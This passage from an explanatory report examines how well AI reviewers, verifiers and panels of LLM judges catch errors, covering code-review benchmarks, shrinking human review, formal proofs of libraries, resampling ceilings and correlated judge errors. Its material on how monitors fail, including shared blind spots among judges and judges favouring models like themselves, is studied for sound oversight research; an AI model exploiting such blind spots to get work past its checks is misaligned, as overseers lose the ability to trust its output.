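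Outside benchmarks show weaker results. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for Codex users, summarises a test in which four review agents together passed 41.5% of the benchmark's tests and Codex alone passed 20.1%. Yet 84% of the agents' comments were useful, because they often raised real issues that the tests didn't cover. Another benchmark uses 200 real pull requests and 1,505 review comments that more than 80 senior engineers had verified. OpenCodeReview, which also filters out invented comments, reached an F1 score of 25.1% on it with Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Code reached 11.6% (Vaughan, 2026). Those scores measure agreement with a fixed list of issues, so, like Song's, they probably understate precision.

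### Why precision comes before recall

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some real bugs to get fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value,

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what it saves if it is, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging shows that a comment is worth posting only if

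*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. For a bug that would waste two hours later, the reviewer should comment if its confidence is above 21%. For a bug that would waste half an hour, the threshold is 60%. A spelling mistake that would waste five minutes is not worth mentioning even at 100% confidence, because checking the comment takes longer than that.

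The formula treats each comment separately, but engineers judge a reviewer by its past comments. Suppose one reviewer finds 60% of bugs but raises so many false alarms that engineers read only half of its comments, while another finds 40% and engineers read all of its comments. The first reviewer then prevents 30% of the bugs and the second prevents 40%. Anthropic's documentation suggests ways to limit unhelpful comments, such as capping the minor comments in one review and dropping new minor comments after the first round, so that a one-line fix does not go through seven rounds of remarks about style.

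A critic used in training can raise more false alarms than one that reviews code for people, because nobody has to read them. OpenAI therefore uses separate reviewers for the two purposes.

### Bugs that reach users

The most useful measure of a reviewer is the number of bugs that still reach users, but few figures exist. Trębacz and colleagues say that merged changes at OpenAI need follow-up fixes less often than before, but give no numbers. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Meta's automatic reviewer examined more than 535,000 changes and let more than 331,000 into the code, with one-fiftieth as many production incidents as for code that people reviewed. RADAR stands for "Risk Aware Diff Auto Review", and a system that accepts low-risk changes and leaves the others to people would have a much lower incident rate even if it reviewed poorly. A fair test would randomly assign similar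 changes to RADAR or to people.

Another way to measure what review misses is to test models on old bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 logic errors from released versions of widely used software, including the database SQLite. Anthropic gave its models the code as it was before each repair. A model got credit only if it produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently, so the score did not depend on anyone's opinion.

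Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that progress came from models remembering the bugs. When Anthropic asked about the bugs without showing any code, its recent models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed before 2025. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

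In a companion test, Claude Mythos 5 reviewed code as an agent and found 11 bugs when it had only the code, and 20 when Anthropic also told it which rule the program was supposed to obey. So the model could nearly always show that a program broke a rule when it knew the rule, but often failed to work out the rule itself. Nie and colleagues found the same gap between naming a fault and confirming one in their work on proofs.

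OpenAI's reviewer also caught a large share of the serious bugs that earlier reviews had found and people had confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation that writing the code took. But when Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code that Codex had written than on code that people had written. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs. The test can't measure how many, because it includes only bugs that someone has already noticed.

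### The human reviewer as a layer

Both companies leave the final decision to people, and the Codex team warns that engineers may take a clean review as a guarantee. How much people add depends on whether they have time to read the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers until April 2026, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month.

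The total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. Review changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

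People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though the share that received written comments fell from 39% to 21%. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of reviews with written comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose to about nine times its earlier level, as their share grew from 11% to 32%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without commenting.

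Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than unlabelled ones of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the extra time seems to have gone into understanding the code rather than reworking it.

The company's crude measures of quality did not get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The study by He and colleagues was independent of the company, which makes it some of the better evidence on escaped defects. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, since these measures miss production incidents, security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also cannot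 show whether the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, because the generators were improving at the same time.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and that share stayed level. For the heaviest users of coding agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Those developers already got less review before agents arrived, so agents explain at most part of the gap.

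The shortage is worse for security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and by late May 2026 outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that 1,726 of those checked, or 90.8%, were real. The firms probably did not receive a random sample, so the rest may well contain a higher share of false alarms.

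People also corrected the model's severity ratings. Of the 27 flaws with an official identifier, the model had rated eight as critical, and only one of those kept that rating. The maintainers lowered a flaw in the Temporal server from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That kind of fact is hard to determine from the source code. A team that worked through the reports in the model's order would therefore have started with the wrong ones.

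### What tests leave out

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. It doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment, but it checks only that input. Programmers often measure a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. A function that averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by their count reaches 100% coverage with the single test list 1, 2, 3, but still crashes on an empty list.

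The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) describes a bug in CGIF, a library for making GIF images. Anthropic noted that tests covering every line and branch could still miss the bug, because only a particular sequence of operations triggers it. Incorrect programs can pass whole test suites for the same reason.

Fuzzing extends testing by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. It still tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Trying every eight-byte input at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

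### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification covers all those inputs at once with a mathematical proof about the program. A small proof checker examines the proof step by step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, as Lean does in mathematics, and the model has to try again.

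Verification used to take experts years, which ruled it out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library to see if it crashes. Claude turned each test into a precise statement, such as that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program crash, and then proved it. Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, checked the proofs, so nobody has to read their roughly 180 million lines.

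RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), two Russian-language news reports, set out what the proofs cover:

- They concern 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library, and not everything the libraries can do.
- They apply to the compiled machine code for RISC-V, one family of processors, so a version compiled for another processor would need its own proof.
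- The programs run as a single thread, include all the library code they need and run on a mathematical model of Linux.
- The guarantee holds only for the stated properties and for inputs up to the size limit.

Within those limits, a proof gives a much stronger guarantee than any reviewer's approval. Trying to prove that programs could not crash also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, sometimes for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions safe.

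Most of these proofs don't show that the libraries produce correct output. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could still be proved never to crash. The project went further in at least one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's published specification. As with Lean theorems, someone still has to check the formal statement. This is easier for the crash proofs because their statements came from existing tests, so Claude had less room to choose a convenient claim.

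The compression program lean-zip shows how narrow a correct theorem can be. One of its main theorems, which Lean has checked, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing would also satisfy this theorem. The blog kirancodes.me reports that its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with fuzzing tools for a weekend. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found one flaw in the part that reads archive files, which the proofs did not cover, and another in Lean's own runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run.

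## Several AI judges voting on the same answer

A model that works with a proof checker such as Rocq can keep trying until a proof passes. When ordinary tests or language models do the checking, wrong answers can pass too, and developers have to decide whether to use computing power to generate more answers or to have more judges check each one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar worked out the benefit of each option, using answers and verdicts that other research groups had released.

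A model can generate a correct answer but submit a wrong one. When Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct could make thousands of attempts, it produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43% of them.

### The precision ceiling

As before, *p* is the chance that the generator is right, and *t* and *f* are the chances that the critic accepts a right and a wrong answer. An attempt has three possible outcomes. It is right and accepted with probability *pt*, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, and otherwise rejected. The chance that the critic accepts an attempt is therefore

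*s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the system makes *N* independent attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, it has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. Whatever it submits is right with probability *pt*/*s*. Multiplying the two gives

chance of submitting a right answer = (*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

More attempts increase only the second factor, which can't exceed 1, so the success rate levels off at the precision ceiling, *pt*/(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For the generator and critic in the town council example, with *p* = 0.7, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, that is 0.665/0.725, or 91.7%, as in the first section.

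| Attempts | At least one is right | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66.5% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 89.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

Five attempts give almost all of the benefit here. Real problems vary in difficulty, so extra attempts raise the success rate more slowly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

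Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found the ceiling in programming, using two sets of short coding tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The few tests supplied with each task served as the critic, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models could not match a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the supplied tests were wrong.

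In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read Llama and Qwen solutions that had reached the right final answer. Some of these solutions used faulty reasoning, and generating more solutions to choose from did not make this less common. Automatic scoring of final answers therefore overstates the highest usable accuracy, at least for a reader who needs sound reasoning as well as the right answer.

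### When to stop trying

The table above assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, each rejection makes it more likely that the current task is hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the answers the critic accepts are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, the generator solves easy tasks (58% of the total) 87% of the time and hard tasks (42%) 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt, if the tests rejected all the earlier ones.

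| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Tests pass a right program | Tests pass a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

By the third attempt, a wrong program is more likely to be accepted than a right one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the generator should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is twice as large, it should stop after one.

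Stroebl and colleagues replayed real attempts by four Llama models, setting the penalty for a wrong program at four times the value of a right one. The best limit was never more than five attempts, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. Wrong programs increased much more slowly for some other models, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Checking a single attempt

With one attempt, the formula reduces to *pt*, which cannot exceed *p*. So a critic that can only accept or reject cannot raise the number of problems solved, and each right answer it rejects lowers that number.

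Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI agents to fix. An agent that submitted one unchecked attempt per problem fixed 32.5% of them. When it submitted the attempt only if a language-model verifier rated it more likely right than wrong, it fixed 25.1%, because the verifier blocked nearly a quarter of the correct fixes.

This scoring counts submitting nothing and submitting a bad fix equally as failures. A company that would rather have no fix than a broken one might still want the filter. But if the aim is to solve as many problems as possible, the filter needs other attempts to choose from. Iyengar's method for dividing a budget, which sets its rules from a small sample with known answers, used no verifier when there was one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

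### Condorcet's jury theorem

Since the ceiling depends on the critic's error rates, a natural response is to build a better critic out of several. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for doing this in 1785. Suppose *M* voters, where *M* is odd, choose between two options, and each is right with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

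the sum, for *k* from (*M* + 1)/2 to *M*, of C(*M*, *k*) × *c*ᵏ × (1 − *c*)ᴹ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If *c* is above one half, this chance rises towards 1 as voters join. With *c* = 0.7, three voters are right 78.4% of the time and nine are right 90.1% of the time. If *c* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority worse.

The theorem requires independent votes because the gain comes from errors cancelling out. Nine voters who always agree are right exactly as often as one. If nine voters are each right 70% of the time but nearly all fail on the same hard questions, the group will get those questions wrong however the votes are counted.

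Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show how independent votes would look to someone who doesn't know the right answer. If fourteen advisers vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases, with ties settled at random. When the vote splits eight to six, the majority is right in 84.5% of cases. Some disagreement is normal even in an ideal panel, and almost constant agreement may be a sign that the members share errors.

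### When more votes hurt

Judges who accept or reject an answer have one chance of being right when the answer is correct and another when it is wrong. Iyengar therefore gives each answer its own acceptance rate, the share of judges who would accept it, and treats the votes on that answer as independent draws. A majority vote pushes the chance of acceptance further from one half. An answer that 25% of judges would accept gets past a majority of nine only 5% of the time, while one that 75% would accept gets past 95% of the time. If the second answer is wrong, the vote is more likely to accept it than a single judge would be.

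Whether the ceiling falls depends on what happens to right answers at the same time. For a given generator, the ceiling depends only on the ratio *t*/*f*, by which approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right. Nine votes lower the ceiling compared with one vote if, and only if,

*f* with nine votes / *f* with one vote > *t* with nine votes / *t* with one vote.

So more votes hurt only when false acceptances grow by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers fool three-quarters of judges and the rest fool one in twenty. Endless voting then raises false acceptance from 47% to 60%. If every right answer convinces 60% of judges, voting also raises true acceptance from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling for a generator that is right 40% of the time rises from 46.0% to 52.6%. If instead 90% of right answers convince every judge and the others convince none,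 voting leaves true acceptance at 90%, and the same generator's ceiling falls from 56.1% to 50.0%.

### Two sets of questions, eight judges

Iyengar tested the condition on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to two sets of questions, using verdicts from eight language-model judges. Each vote came from a judge picked at random, so the same judge could vote more than once on an answer.

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, going from one vote to nine raised false acceptance by about 5%, from 0.507 to 0.534, and true acceptance by less than 3%, from 0.931 to 0.955. For a generator that is right 80% of the time, the accuracy ceiling falls from 88.0% to 87.7%. This follows from the overlap described in the first section, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

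The extra votes did very little harm but mostly wasted computing power. When Iyengar calculated the ceiling separately for each problem, nine votes lowered it on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved, and the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

The nine votes achieved so little partly because they overlapped, but also because a single judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. That is no better than chance on those answers, and in that case the jury theorem doesn't guarantee that adding votes helps. Even if the nine votes had been fully independent, with every wrong answer equally likely to pass, the ceiling for the same generator would have been only about 88.6%.

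On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes cut false acceptance by a quarter and raised true acceptance by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question, 3.3 with sixteen and 4.8 with 64. Voting helps reject wrong answers that only a minority of the judges accept, so such answers must have been more common on GPQA.

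Votes also use computing power that could have gone into more answers. When each vote used as much computing power as an attempt, always taking nine votes scored 1.7 points below the best split of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always taking one vote scored 0.1 points below the best split on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

A team can find out which case it is in by scoring a sample of answers with known results. Iyengar's method used 32 attempts per question on a separate set of GPQA questions to predict gains of 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6 points, which were very close to the real ones. A version that used the same average acceptance rates for every question predicted more than twice the real gain, because the judges' accuracy varied by question.

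### Stronger generators and subtler errors

A critic's false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on HumanEval, using the supplied tests as the critic and the extended tests as the truth. The supplied tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking the models by false acceptance rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by ability, and the same pattern appeared on MBPP. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs that a short list of tests leaves out, rather than on ordinary inputs as a weak model's do.

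This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that false positives are more common for weaker models, because they measured residual error, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. With false acceptance rates of 1.5% and 31%, 11.9% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3.3% of GPT-4o's. The stronger model is still the safer choice, but the tests catch a much smaller share of its wrong programs.

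Language-model critics show a similar pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. As generators became stronger, critics caught a much smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of their right ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested more capable critics on difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models.

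A weaker generator can gain more from the same critic. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4o filtered the answers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, the accuracy gap between the smaller and the larger shrank by 75.7%. It is much easier for a small model to catch up with a slightly larger one that uses the same critic than with GPT-4o.

For critics that give scores, part of the effect comes from the pass mark. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 and found that, at a fixed pass mark, 16 of them passed a larger share of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Resetting the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers got through reduced that number to nine. A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore measure the critic again. If the critic gives scores rather than running a fixed list of tests, moving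 the pass mark may repair it.

### Requiring every check to pass

A system can also submit an answer only if every check approves it, instead of counting votes. Strict rules like this did better than majority voting in the mathematical proof examples. Han (2026) calculates how quickly the benefit of each further check shrinks in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*.

In Han's main example, half of the generator's answers are right, the critic never rejects a right answer, and it passes 30% of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. Han instead assumes that some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Then 95.3% of the answers that pass are right, and wrong answers are about twenty times as common among them.

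The reason is that each check sees only the errors that all the earlier ones missed. With Han's numbers, the first check passes 30% of wrong answers. The second passes 51% of those that remain, the third 62%, the fourth 69% and the fifth 74%. If the critic misses some errors every time, accuracy again has a ceiling. With half of the answers right and one wrong answer in ten impossible for the critic to catch, the share of accepted answers that are right can't exceed 90.9%, however many checks are run.

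Real critics also reject right answers, and Han shows that further checks can then lower reliability. This happens when fewer right answers than wrong ones pass nearly every time. After many checks, most of the remaining answers are convincing errors, even if the critic is much better than chance on a single reading. Han tested the theory on simulated data, so the numbers do not describe any particular critic. Han recommends changing the model or the source of evidence instead of adding checks.

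### Judges from 2025 and 2026

The data that Iyengar reanalysed come mostly from models of 2023 to 2025, and newer judges are more accurate. Newer tests suggest that they still share many of their errors. Researchers often summarise this with the effective number of votes,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *ρ* = 0 every judge counts fully, and with *ρ* = 1 they count as one. However large the panel, the figure can't exceed 1/*ρ*.

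Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers pick the better of two responses on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known answers. The nine votes were equivalent to two independent votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.5% predicted for independent judges. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, though a user would need the correct answers to identify that judge.

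On a harder task, classifying how one sentence relates to another, Kohli found that the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, on which the panel was right only 63.1% of the time. *JuryProbe* allows for shared errors by checking the riskier approvals against sources.

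The most recent models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly, and their majority vote was correct on 93.3%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs about safety, the judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

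Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the panel's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the three best models alone. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel holds, but does not predict how often its majority will be right. A weak judge can be independent because it makes errors that no other judge makes.

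*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that mark work against a list of criteria. A jury of three language models, using the median of their scores, repeated 73 of the 84 most confident errors of a specialised judging model. A jury was not significantly more accurate than the single judge in any of four comparisons.

### Asking one judge again, or asking it something else

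Kwok and colleagues had a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly compare successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. It scored the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time with one reading and about 77.5% with the average of sixteen. Averaging reduces random variation between readings but not the errors the judge makes every time. Kwok and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains from additional readings to those errors.

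Changing how the judge reports its score made one judgment about as accurate as sixteen ordinary ones. A language model calculates a probability for each possible score before writing one down. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score, and so gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which removed the ties.

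The judge used this method, with several readings and three separate criteria, to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2. A single attempt solved 83.1% of the tasks, the chosen attempts solved 86.5%, and perfect choices would have solved 92.1%. The judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain, even though it was an older model than the generator.

Splitting the question also helped. Kwok and colleagues asked the judge separately whether an attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and ran without errors. The judge scored between 75.2% and 76.4% on each question, and combining the three raised the score to 78.3%.

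*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies a similar idea to identifying members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Its three classifiers ran on the same model but received the material in different forms, and they tended to make different mistakes. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

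## Panels of different models and the errors they share

A panel of models can answer a question directly instead of judging an existing answer. Each model works separately, and the system submits the most common answer. Developers often build such panels from several companies' models, expecting the models to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that expectation on more than 350 models.

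### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong option. On Stanford's HELM, where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

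Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM. The researchers' regression implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation better than average, the figure is about 74%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

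Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. In its simplest form, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong, and

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

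Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. This makes a panel of the most accurate models less useful than its members' scores suggest. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel that classified pairs of sentences improved when models ranked between 15th and 32nd replaced some of the top six, because the top models largely duplicated each other.

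### Judges that mark up models like themselves

Shared errors also affect a critic that comes from a different company than the generator. Suppose a critic works out its own answer and accepts the generator's if the two match. Its false acceptance rate is then

*f* = chance that the critic is also wrong × chance that its wrong answer is the same one.

If the critic fails on half of the questions the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If their wrong answers matched only by chance on four-option questions, it would accept 17%.

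Kim and colleagues simulated critics of this kind on the leaderboard data. Each critic overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 others as right or wrong, without a reference answer. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge's marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 51%. Accuracy explains part of the correlation, because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy,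 correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, all statistically significant. They could not show that similarity causes the higher marks, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

### Votes that lose to the best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the worst 57.7%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. That figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because agreement is automatic on a question that only one model missed.

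A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, six points below the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from legal sources, not from consensus. Their data support the milder conclusion that the vote is a better choice than a model picked at random for someone who has no answer key to identify the best one. The average model was right 74.6% of the time, and the vote beat eleven of the fifteen. Still, if 15 models of this accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

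Weighting the votes can close the gap. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, studied seven models on 555 four-option questions. The best was right 95.3% of the time, and the most common answer was right 88.6% of the time. They then gave each model's vote the weight

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the model's accuracy on other questions with known answers, adjusted for the subject. Accuracy alone would give the best model a weight of 3.0 and the three weakest a combined weight of 2.3, so those three could no longer outvote it. The weighted vote was right 96.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best model.

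Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a similar benefit in forecasting. Fifteen models estimated the probabilities of events on a prediction market, and Douven learned how to weight them from 160 older questions. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than any single model's forecasts or simple averages. Both methods need past questions with known answers and assume that each model's strengths carry over to new questions.

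Predicting which model will be right on a particular question is harder. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) asked a small GPT-5 model to send each question to whichever of 15 models was most likely to answer it correctly. The GPT-5 model sent every question to the same model, the best one overall.

### A jury that never sees the answers

Ning Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel in a different role, trying to pick a correct answer from several candidates. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each problem. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates or each other's work. The system then chose the candidate that matched the most jurors' answers.

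Liu compared this jury with two methods that needed less compute. One chose the most common of the twelve answers, and the other had Qwen score its own answers from 0 to 10. The last column shows how often at least one candidate was right, which is the most any method could achieve.

| Problems | Most common answer | Qwen's own scores | Jury | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a US school contest (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
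| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The AIME result is the most striking, but the jury's lead over the most common answer was only six problems out of 30. The seven-point gain on OlympiadBench is better evidence because it was measured on many more problems. On GPQA, the gain over the most common answer could be due to chance.

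The jury may have won partly because its members were better than Qwen at these problems, and not only because they made different mistakes. Answering AIME 2024 directly, the three jurors and Qwen together got 70% right. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered accuracy to 50%, and removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

To separate the two effects, Liu compared panels of two to four different models with panels that asked a single model the same number of times, averaged over all four models. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, they ranged from 0.8 points worse to 3.6 points better. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different companies. Using different companies' models therefore made errors less alike, but accuracy improved greatly on only one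 of the three benchmarks.

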